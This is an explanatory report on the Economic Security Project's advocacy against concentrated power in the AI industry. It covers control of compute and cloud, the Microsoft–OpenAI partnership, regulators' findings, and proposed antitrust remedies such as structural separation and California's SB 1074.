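# The Economic Security Project on Concentrated Power in the AI Industry

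## What the Economic Security Project is and how it came to work on AI

The Economic Security Project (ESP) is an American nonprofit that campaigns for a guaranteed income and against monopolies. Since 2023 it has also argued that a few large technology companies control the resources needed to build advanced AI, and that government should respond with competition law and publicly owned computing. ESP is mainly an advocacy group and grantmaker, and its writings on AI are few and short. The main ones are an event summary, a co-signed letter, a workshop paper, a newspaper commentary and a policy brief.

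### Cash first, then monopoly

Chris Hughes, Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren launched the group within days of the 2016 presidential election, according to ESP's *This movement — and our team — is growing* (2022). Hughes had co-founded Facebook in 2004 and directed digital organising for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, according to Brookings' *Chris Hughes*. Foster also came from online campaigning, and the Milken Institute's *Natalie Foster* lists earlier posts at MoveOn.org, the Sierra Club and Obama's Organizing for America. All three founders still sit on the board, which Hughes chairs, and Taylor Jo Isenberg is executive director, according to ESP's *Board of Directors*.

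ESP's first cause was guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with no conditions on how people spend the money. Its *Timeline* starts in 2016, when more than 100 entrepreneurs, activists, researchers and philanthropists signed on to promote direct cash. A year later, at an ESP conference, Mayor Michael Tubbs of Stockton, California, announced the first pilot that ESP backed. Payments began in February 2019. By October 2022 ESP counted 100 pilots in 30 states, with 38,000 people receiving monthly payments. ESP also campaigned for tax credits, including the 2021 expansion of the federal Child Tax Credit.

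ESP came to its second cause, monopoly, through Facebook. In 2019 Hughes published an article in the *New York Times* calling on the government to break up the company, and that October ESP announced a $10 million Anti-Monopoly Fund to pay for organising, research and policy work by other groups. Inside Philanthropy's *Anti-Monopoly Money* (2019) reported that ESP had until then focused primarily on guaranteed income. ESP's *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019) names the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Hewlett Foundation and Omidyar Network among the early partners. Only Ford's share is easy to trace. Ford Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* lists a $1 million grant for the purpose, made formally to the Hopewell Fund, a separate nonprofit.

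ESP had planned to close the fund in March 2021 but continued the work. In July 2022 it hosted Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at an event on antimonopoly research. Hendrix (2022) published the transcript in *Expanding Antimonopoly Thinking to Pursue Social, Racial and Economic Justice*. Becky Chao, ESP's director of antimonopoly at the time and later the main author of its AI papers, told the audience that ESP had entered the field because concentrated power affects how the economy works and for whom. ESP's 2022 update linked the two causes by saying that one campaign puts cash into people's pockets and the other keeps corporations out of them.

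In 2024 ESP took in $14.6 million, nearly all of it from contributions and grants, spent $10.2 million and employed 37 people, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. About $1.6 million of its $8.2 million in programme spending went to "shaping markets", a category that includes a series of expert conversations on AI as well as work on housing, health care, childcare and public grocery stores. AI was therefore a small part of what ESP's national staff did that year. In the same return, ESP calls "public options" (services that government provides alongside private ones) the next phase of its antimonopoly work, which helps to explain why publicly owned computing appears so early in its AI proposals.

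### Which body lobbies and which one sponsors bills

ESP is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. Its affiliate, Economic Security Project Action, is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, which can lobby far more but whose donors get no deduction. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* puts the affiliate's revenue at $4.6 million in 2024, up from $2.5 million the year before. The two organisations are legally separate but share staff, and Hughes, Foster and Isenberg hold the same posts in both.

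The action group, Economic Security Project Action, is the one registered to lobby in Washington. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2020) lists two tax credits and a cost-of-living refund as its issues, none of them related to AI.

ESP's legislative work on AI has run mostly through California. On 30 January 2024 the Economic Security Project (2024) announced a state affiliate, Economic Security California, whose agenda included AI, guaranteed income, antitrust and tax policy. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it or campaigns for it, and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. Economic Security California Action, the arm that sponsors bills, was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis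 also lists it as one of three sponsors of SB 53, the narrower successor. ESP's 2024 tax return lists the national action group as its only related tax-exempt organisation, which suggests that the California group is a branch of that body rather than a separate corporation.

### The terms the argument depends on

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. In practice it means data centres full of specialised chips, which developers use to train an AI model and then to run it for users. Cloud providers own these data centres and rent out their capacity. In a guest commentary for CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), Foster named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three dominant providers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Laws usually use similar wording. For example, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They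 Are Saying* describes SB 53 as covering "the most advanced AI models".

The AI stack is a series of layers, with the companies in each depending on those in the layer beneath. For example, a start-up might sell an application that drafts contracts by sending each request to a model that another company trained. That company probably rents its compute from a cloud provider, which buys chips. The start-up's customers see only the application, but a company at any lower layer could affect them by refusing service or raising its prices. Much of ESP's case concerns firms that operate on several layers.

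Antitrust law is the older body of rules on competition. In the United States, it forbids rivals to agree on prices, forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, and lets the government block mergers that would substantially reduce competition. A firm does not break the law just by being large. The FTC and the Department of Justice enforce these rules at the federal level, mostly case by case. ESP prefers the wider term "antimonopoly", which Chao described at the 2022 event as going beyond antitrust and competition policy to questions of power and democratic values. In practice, the antimonopoly approach adds rules that bind dominant firms before anyone has proved a violation.

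### The first AI documents, 2023 and 2024

ESP's first substantial statement on AI was a public conversation between Hughes and Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy research centre. ESP organised the event, and its short write-up, *Antimonopoly in the Age of AI* (25 October 2023), reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, attended. The write-up also lists the remedies that ESP has returned to since: separate ownership of the layers of the stack, equal treatment for customers, and a public option for AI. The conversation was urgent because President Biden was about to issue an executive order on AI.

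Sitaraman has been ESP's closest intellectual ally on the subject. ESP also gave his university, Vanderbilt, $222,000 in 2024, the largest grant on its tax return for that year. The return lists the purpose as general support and names no department, so it doesn't show that ESP funded Sitaraman's AI research. The grant is still a reason not to count his views and ESP's as independent.

Six weeks after the event, on 4 December 2023, ESP signed a letter to Lael Brainard, director of the White House National Economic Council. The Tech Oversight Project (2023) is listed first among the eleven signatories, which also include the American Economic Liberties Project, the Open Markets Institute and Public Knowledge. The signatories welcomed Biden's executive order but complained that it did too little about competition. The letter shows what ESP was willing to endorse, but it does not show who in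 the coalition wrote which part.

Officials from the council, the FTC and the Justice Department had already heard from outside advocates at a January session on competition policy and AI (White House, 2024). ESP's announcement of its California affiliate mentions a White House meeting that month, presumably the same one.

In April 2024 ESP held a workshop with 35 experts on AI and political economy, including technologists, scholars, union representatives and funders. The seven-page report on it, *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (Chao, 2024), came out that June and is ESP's fullest early statement on AI. The paper thanks Sitaraman, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the large technology companies), the organiser Andrea Dehlendorf and the team at Omidyar Network, one of the Anti-Monopoly Fund's early partners. It contains no market data or new research,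 and it acknowledges that the group had no conclusive answers. It refers readers to AI Now and Sitaraman's centre for analysis of who controls what.

### AI as a source of power

The 2024 paper starts from political economy, meaning the study of how political power and economic arrangements shape each other. ESP took much of this outlook from the legal scholars it had been funding and hosting. At the 2022 event, Amy Kapczynski of the Law and Political Economy Project, which co-hosted it, said that politics and the economy cannot be separated and that law constructs both in essential respects. On that view, no market is simply free, because legislators and judges have already decided who may own what and on what terms, and they can change those decisions.

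Chao's paper applies this to AI. Because AI is a tool, the important questions are whose interests it will serve and who gets to decide. Chao argues that corporations now decide, and that they use data, labour and energy to make profits for shareholders. Chao traces this to a policy choice, the hands-off approach that American governments took to earlier digital technology. Governments eventually regulated banking, pharmaceuticals and transport when problems arose there, and Chao wants the same for technology. The aim is to move power from the dominant companies to workers, users, small businesses and government, through law and organising.

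The paper's conclusion goes beyond antitrust. Its table of policy tools has 18 entries under the headings regulate, enforce and build, and only about five deal with competition or public infrastructure. The rest cover areas such as privacy, labour law, civil rights, copyright and the environment. This breadth is sensible, because several competing AI companies could spy on their workers as thoroughly as one could. But the paper leaves open how much of the harm comes from concentration and how much from weak rules that would matter in any market.

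The paper also covers opposing views only briefly. It acknowledges that some people reject its approach, but the opposition it describes is mostly companies spending money to stop regulation. It does not address the argument that light regulation helped American technology firms innovate. It addresses concerns about government more directly, and one of its open questions is how to give the state a larger role when governments have abused their power over marginalised communities.

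### From public computing to household costs

Over the next two years, ESP moved towards specific measures. In September 2024, while Newsom was deciding on SB 1047, Economic Security Project Action published a YouGov poll under a headline announcing national support for the bill. Its California arm was one of the bill's sponsors, so the poll is best read as campaign material. Foster's commentary, an opinion article for a general audience, followed in January 2025, after Newsom had vetoed the bill. It asked legislators to revive one part of the bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Newsom signed SB 53, which provides for the cluster, in September 2025. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presents the law as the result of a campaign lasting several years.

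ESP's most detailed AI document is *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a policy brief by Chao dated 9 April 2026. Competition is now the third of its four headings.

- The first heading is income support. The brief proposes better unemployment insurance, health coverage that does not depend on an employer and an income floor for displaced workers. It also discusses changes to a tax code that, on research it cites by Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, favours investment in software and robots over labour.
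- Worker protection comes next, with limits on surveillance at work and on algorithms that set pay. One example is nursing apps that show different workers different rates for shifts.
- The section on markets covers public investment in computing and antimonopoly tools.
- The last heading is household costs. Here the brief covers personalised pricing, electricity bills near data centres, and rent-setting software from the company RealPage, which it says raised rents by an average of $70 a month.

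The 2026 brief takes its wider frame from ESP's earlier work on affordability. In October 2025, Chao and Mike Konczal, ESP's senior director of policy and research, published a set of papers on the subject, including "Dual Drivers: Broken Markets & Broken Incomes", according to ESP's publications list. The brief applies that pairing of markets and incomes to AI, which reunites the organisation's two original causes.

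The tone is also more cautious than in the 2024 paper, which aimed to tackle concentrated power "at its roots". The brief says that policymakers should consider antimonopoly solutions "in specific contexts", refers to what "may be a risk", and says that all its ideas need further analysis and experimentation. It keeps the core claim that a small set of corporations must not dictate how society uses AI.

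The AI industry also likes the idea of cash payments, which raises a difficulty that ESP seems well aware of. Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has funded basic-income experiments, and that OpenAI had released its own plan for sharing the gains from AI a week earlier. Payments alone would leave control of the technology where it is, so the brief warns against using them to justify replacing workers or as a substitute for giving those workers a say. Teri Olle, who directs the California group, told Politico that OpenAI had not yet backed the kinds of policies it was suggesting.

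ESP has added little on AI since then. ESP's *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026), an update by Isenberg dated 30 April, condenses the brief and gives tax reform its own heading. It says ESP will focus next on cash for people between jobs, stronger antitrust laws and tax reform. It calls these "no-regret ideas", presumably because they would be worth having however AI develops. On 6 May ESP posted a release from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes Economic Security California, urging California's attorney general to reopen his agreement with OpenAI over its charitable assets. That release was the latest dated AI item on ESP's news list in early June 2026.

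## How control of compute, cloud, data and investment is said to concentrate AI

ESP argues that compute is so expensive that most developers of large models rent it from a handful of cloud providers. Those providers also sell models and applications, so they compete with many of their customers and may have reason to refuse them capacity, charge them more or favour their own products. It adds that investment partnerships tie the leading developers to particular cloud providers, and that large platforms have a further advantage in the data they already hold.

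In its April 2026 brief, the Economic Security Project wrote that "a handful of gatekeepers provide cloud services, computing power, and chips", and that developers could not build or deliver their products without them. The 2023 letter that ESP signed with the Tech Oversight Project said more bluntly that the cost of infrastructure "already gives Big Tech giants a built-in advantage", and called efforts to control AI companies through minority stakes dangerous to competition. Neither document contains market shares or examines a particular deal, so most of the evidence has to come from regulators.

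### The FTC's study of three partnerships

FTC staff published the most detailed American evidence in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information from companies for a study, even without an enforcement case in mind. The FTC sent orders in January 2024 to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and collected material until that September. The amounts below come from press reports and company statements that the staff compiled.

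| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments total about $24 billion. The staff called the arrangement "circular spending" because much of the money returns to the investor as cloud fees. Anthropic committed more money to Google than Google invested in Anthropic.

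The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, and expensive for a partnered developer to change cloud provider. They were also concerned that the partnerships gave the providers confidential information about companies they compete with. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they said measuring the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope.

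The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, according to the agency's announcement. But Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dismissed the section on concerns as speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His objection to the staff's predictions is fair, since three deals can't show how a whole industry will develop. It applies less to the companies' internal documents cited in the report, which record what the companies were thinking at the time.

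### Who supplies compute

Those documents support the first step of ESP's argument. One cloud provider wrote that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the compute available for training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and predicted that models would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

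Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described cloud services as "highly concentrated markets" in its decision *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It had provisionally found that Microsoft and Amazon were among the largest cloud providers in the UK. It had also found that those two companies and Google had strong positions in "accelerated compute", the specialised computing that AI needs. These findings cover only the UK, but the same three companies are the largest cloud providers worldwide.

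Demand for AI chips has at times exceeded supply. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent them. One provider admitted internally that year that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts and could not sign long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips and hoarding them. That is close to what ESP fears, although it shows large customers crowding out small ones during a shortage rather than a provider deliberately withholding chips from a rival.

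Chips are a separate bottleneck from cloud services, though ESP's brief treats the two together. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with its own chips, and the company estimated in May 2023 that four million developers used it. Developers who switch to other chips therefore have to rewrite their code. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed their own chips, which could weaken Nvidia's position. But customers can only rent those chips through the company that designed them, so a developer who switches to them becomes more dependent on a cloud provider.

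### When the supplier is also a rival

A cloud provider that turns away a rival AI developer loses revenue, and the developer may go to a competitor. Turning it away is profitable only if the provider's own products gain more than its cloud business loses, which is most likely when compute is scarce. An equity stake in another developer makes this more tempting, because the provider also benefits when that developer's competitors fall behind. The FTC staff raised this as a possibility. ESP's brief is just as tentative and gives no example of a provider restricting an AI company's access. The closest case is the FTC's separate investigation into whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other clouds.

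There is better evidence that the providers learn a lot from their partners. One provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for seeing what infrastructure AI would need. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's. One regarded the partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete, and according to another document, a developer "continues to feel competitive threat" from the provider that funded it. The FTC removed the companies' names before publication, so readers can't tell how many of these remarks come from the same partnership.

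In at least one partnership, the contract also effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Moving to another cloud provider is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

ESP's allies Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) draw the broader conclusion that the structure of the AI market may inhibit innovation. The FTC's summary of its study quotes a Vanderbilt law professor, presumably Sitaraman, as saying that a provider that operates on several layers can copy a start-up's idea into its own products, which leaves others with less reason to invent. This effect is plausible, but none of the sources ESP relies on measure it.

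The last step, data, has the least support. Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold large amounts of text, images and video from products such as search engines and office software, and outside developers cannot access much of it. This data has become more valuable because developers have already trained on a large part of the public internet. At least one developer in the FTC study sought training data from its partner's products. But FTC staff listed the effect of such data on other developers as a question still to explore, and ESP's 2026 brief does not make the data argument in its section on competition.

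### Microsoft and OpenAI

ESP has said very little about the best-known partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2023 letter names Microsoft's holding in OpenAI as one of several "strategic minority stakes", and the 2026 brief doesn't mention OpenAI. The deal is still the best test of the argument, because regulators have published a lot about it and its terms have changed often.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed amount in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to the CMA. These investments totalled $13 billion, and Microsoft added more in October 2024. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier and received a share of its revenue and an exclusive licence to most of its technology. OpenAI also had to buy supercomputer capacity that Microsoft built for it. The AI Now Institute, whose work ESP recommends, describes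 the exchange as giving OpenAI cloud resources "at a fraction of the cost" and Microsoft billions in guaranteed business.

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI even though it had no right to appoint a director. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman without telling Microsoft beforehand. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and it then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back as chief executive within four days of his dismissal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to carry on alone.

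During the British investigation, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it. But in September 2024, it made a further submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The CMA withheld the details as commercially confidential. The submission is still some of the best evidence for ESP's view because OpenAI knew the relationship from the inside, but OpenAI was also negotiating with Microsoft over compute, which gave it a reason to complain.

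Microsoft and OpenAI then loosened their exclusive arrangement in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new compute for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI get elsewhere any compute Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. On the same day, OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres.

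Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits up to a limit, reportedly $92 billion. A restructuring that month gave it a 27% equity stake instead, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

The remaining exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI's products still normally launch first on Azure, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explained that, in exchange, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products.

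By then OpenAI had a second large backer. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to the news site Index.vn. By the end of July, Amazon had completed the investment and owned roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the *Financial Times*.

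This history counts against the stronger claims about lock-in. OpenAI depended on a single supplier, Microsoft, for years and still negotiated its way out without an order from a court or regulator. Scrutiny may have helped, since several competition authorities were examining the partnership when Microsoft first loosened its terms. But OpenAI's main alternative was Amazon, another of the three largest cloud providers, in a deal with a similar mix of investment and cloud spending. A small developer could not have bargained in the same way.

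Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as well. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), published in August, takes its figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. In the quarter to 30 September, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. This revenue gives Microsoft a strong reason not to cut OpenAI off. But Microsoft also competes with OpenAI more directly than before, using its own frontier models, which Sweezy (2026) described in June in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

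### Influence without a merger

Competition authorities in Britain and the EU examined whether the partnership amounted to a merger, and both decided that it did not. British law recognises three levels of control over a company: "material influence" over its policy, the practical ability to decide that policy, and legal control. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, which Microsoft accepted. It was too late to review that step, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control.

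In March 2025, the UK's competition regulator concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. Critics suggested that government pressure on regulators to support economic growth had affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

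The CMA also stated that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had mainly worried that other cloud providers and software companies would lose access to OpenAI's models, whereas ESP fears that developers will lose access to a cloud provider's compute.

The European Commission had dropped its merger review by June 2024. The Decoder reported that the Commission had concluded Microsoft had not acquired control "on a lasting basis", which Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, described as the key question. The Commission then asked Microsoft's rivals whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competition, according to Fortune (2024). In a speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished that October, the Commission called such partnerships pro-competitive in principle but warned that exclusive rights could entrench a company's position.

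These decisions support ESP's argument in one respect, because merger law is about control, and a cloud provider can have a great deal of influence over a developer without controlling it. But this gap in merger law is not evidence that such influence causes harm.

### The case that AI is already competitive

By contrast, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in the *New York Times* in February 2026 that AI companies had become fiercely competitive despite fears of monopoly, according to a summary in the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*. Customers can switch easily between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and open models give them further choices.

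Prices are Furman's best evidence. In *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), an extract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he cites an analysis of the price of performance equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) in late 2022 to $0.40, a drop of about 70% a year. The price of the standard $20 monthly subscription has not risen in three years, although the products have improved greatly.

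The ownership of the leading models also supports Furman's argument. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns a major cloud business, and customers the CMA surveyed considered OpenAI's models the best available. Both developers now buy compute from more than one of the largest providers. If control of data centres determined which developers succeeded, Microsoft, Amazon and Google should have been well ahead from the start, with less need to invest billions in other AI companies.

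In its brief, ESP seems to be responding to arguments like Furman's. It grants that consumers may think AI is competitive because they see so many affordable products, but replies that "competition can be fragile" and that the essential layer lies beneath those products. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, illustrate this. They limit what OpenAI or Google can charge, and a customer can run the same files on any cloud with suitable chips. But a company that replaces ChatGPT with a downloaded model on Amazon's servers still needs a cloud provider to supply the chips.

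The partnerships may also have helped keep prices low. Developers could charge less partly because investors covered their losses and cloud providers gave them discounts, and Furman acknowledges that the industry's profits remain uncertain. Prices could rise if that support ended, though developers would still have cheaper ways of running models.

ESP's reply is hard to disprove, which is a weakness. If falling prices and several strong competitors do not count against the argument, ESP needs to say what would. It could check whether developers pay more than a provider's own teams for the same chips, or wait longer to get them. The FTC's documents from 2023 contain hints about waiting times, but ESP has published no such comparison.

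Spending on data centres strengthens ESP's reply. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud services and AI. J.P. Morgan analysts now expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt paper that favours remedies similar to ESP's. The forecasts in ESP's brief range from just over $600 billion between 2026 and 2030 to as much as $8 trillion by 2030. Even at the low end, very few companies could build on that scale. Developers could therefore keep releasing competing models for years while most of them rent computing power from the same few suppliers.

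The same spending is also evidence against a simple account of monopoly, since a company that wanted to keep compute scarce would not build so much of it, and Stargate has brought in new builders. The greater danger may come if the investment fails to pay off. The J.P. Morgan analysts estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. A developer with no other business might not survive a long shortfall, but a cloud provider has other customers. One provider in the FTC's study had already concluded that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner defaulted.

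## The antitrust rules it proposes and what has become of them

ESP wants government to limit what a cloud provider can do to customers that also compete with it. Chao's 2024 paper proposes new laws, including structural separation, which would stop one company from owning businesses on certain layers of the AI stack at once, and data portability and interoperability rules, which would make it easier to leave a supplier. It also lists antitrust cases against individual companies as an option under existing law.

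Each entry in the paper's table is only a line or two long, so the reasoning has to come from the scholars ESP cites. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the AI industry is concentrated because of the structure of the technology. If they are right, new competitors may not be enough to end that concentration. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, list harms from concentration beyond high prices, including weaker investment and innovation, harm to users and threats to national security.

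### A start-up that rents from its competitor

Suppose a start-up has trained a model that checks insurance claims. It rents 500 AI chips from a cloud provider at $2.50 an hour each, or $900,000 a month. The provider then launches its own claims-checking product. Its internal team gets the same chips at cost, $1.50 an hour each, and gets new chips immediately, while the start-up waits four months for them. These advantages could let the provider beat the start-up even if the start-up has the better model.

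Structural separation would force the provider to sell either its cloud business or its claims product. Whoever owned the cloud would then have no competing product to favour, so nobody would need to monitor the queue for chips. Congress similarly barred railways in 1906 from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. But separation would not create another cloud provider, and the existing one could still charge all its customers high prices.

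This is also the most disruptive of the rules. A company that designs chips, runs data centres and trains models can save money by adapting each to the others, and a break-up would sacrifice some of those savings. The rule could also cut off funding, since a strict version that counted a minority stake as ownership would have blocked the cloud providers' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chao does not say whether it would count, or where to divide the industry. Sitaraman describes four layers, from chips to applications, in the LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are active on all of them. Separating cloud services from models would affect the start-up's supplier very differently than separating chips from cloud services would.

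A non-discrimination rule would let the provider keep both businesses. In its 2026 brief, the Economic Security Project says such a rule would require "equal service and equal terms to all similarly-situated customers". This could save the start-up four months by putting it in the same queue as the provider's own team.

Equal prices would help less. The provider could charge its own team $2.50 an hour too, but the extra dollar would only move from one part of the company to another. Companies would also dispute which customers are "similarly situated", since a provider has good reasons to give a discount to a customer who rents 100,000 chips for five years. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need the provider's internal accounts and waiting lists.

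Critics of such rules say that companies will invest less if they must share what they build. The Supreme Court wrote in *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 case about telephone networks, that the chance to charge monopoly prices for a time "induces risk taking that produces innovation and economic growth". The objection is weaker for cloud computing, because providers build data centres largely to rent them out and would still collect the rent. It is stronger where a provider builds mainly for its own models and rents out the spare capacity.

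Portability and interoperability rules would help the start-up leave its provider, because it could take its data in a usable form and its software would work with another provider's systems. These rules interfere least with how a provider runs its business, and the start-up might get better terms just by threatening to leave. They would be of little use if other providers had no chips available, or only chips that needed different code.

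Without a new rule, the start-up could complain to the authorities or sue. The authorities or the start-up would then have to prove that the provider had monopoly power and used it to exclude competitors, which is difficult when there are three large providers. Federal courts also rarely order a company to supply a rival. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, proposes amending the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, as a step towards "compute neutrality". Chao's paper also points to the FTC's broader power to stop "unfair methods of competition".

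Antitrust cases are also slow. The federal government sued Google over its search business in 2020, and a court ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. The judge restricted Google's conduct in 2025 but did not make it sell its Chrome browser, and both sides appealed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), a legislative analysis. Few start-ups could wait that long for a result. The advantage of a court case is that a judge examines evidence about a particular company before ordering it to change.

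### From separation to equal treatment

ESP's emphasis has changed. Its October 2023 event with Sitaraman paired separate ownership of the layers with equal treatment of customers. In 2024, ESP proposed to "mandate structural separation to eliminate conflicts of interest within the AI supply chain", and the table had no entry for non-discrimination. The 2026 brief does not mention structural separation. It recommends considering non-discrimination and interoperability rules "in specific contexts".

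ESP has not explained the change. One likely reason is that its California affiliate was promoting a bill on equal treatment and interoperability, which it had announced three weeks before the brief came out.

The newer position also fits the evidence better. ESP has not identified a provider that cut off an AI rival. If such behaviour is rare, a ban would cost providers relatively little, whereas a break-up would be expensive either way.

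### SB 1074, the bill on self-preferencing

Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026) announced SB 1074, the BASED Act, on 18 March. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the affiliate sponsored it with Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Chao's 2024 paper had suggested recruiting start-ups and their founders as allies, and hundreds of start-ups joined the campaign.

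The bill applied to platforms averaging at least 100 million monthly users in the United States and owned by a company with an average stock-market value of at least $1 trillion. From 2030, private companies' valuations would have counted too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected the bill to cover only Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The bill would have barred those companies from manipulating search rankings to favour their own products and from using other sellers' confidential data to develop competing ones. It would have required them to let customers export their data and to give other businesses the same technical access as their own teams. It also covered AI assistants and AI-written summaries that systematically favoured the platform's products, unless the company could show that it applied the same neutral method to everyone's content.

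The company could have used a safe harbour if it proved that its conduct was narrowly tailored and reasonably necessary for a purpose that helped competition, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm to competition in the same market. Public prosecutors and injured businesses and consumers could have sued, with damages of up to three times the loss.

In May, Kleinbrodt, Brass and colleagues argued that the bill would have outlawed useful features without requiring proof of harm to competition. They are lawyers at Gibson Dunn, a firm that has defended Apple in antitrust litigation. Their examples include fast delivery of Amazon's own goods, preinstalled phone apps and maps in search results. They are right that a plaintiff would not have had to prove such harm. The safe harbour would have let companies defend features like these, but only in court, under a test that no judge had yet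 applied.

The same lawyers cite Europe's Digital Markets Act, which places similar restrictions on large platforms and led Google to remove some clickable maps from its search results. According to a study they describe, people then searched for "google maps" more often, and rival map services gained no appreciable traffic. This is evidence that equal treatment does not always help competitors. But people can choose a map service for free in seconds, while the start-up in the example cannot get the chips its supplier is withholding.

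Google told legislators that the bill's ideas dated from 2021 and that AI had since brought "unprecedented competition". Supporters replied that AI made the bill more urgent, because new companies need app stores, search engines and social media to reach customers, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls*.

Both sides were mostly arguing about how AI products reach the public. The bill would probably not have helped a start-up get compute, even though it covered the three largest cloud companies. It defined a platform as a digital interface that connects businesses with consumers or other businesses. A start-up that rents chips is buying an input, and its customers may never visit the provider's site. A cloud service would also have had to meet the threshold of 100 million users. Nvidia was not on the committee's list, although it was worth far more than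 $1 trillion.

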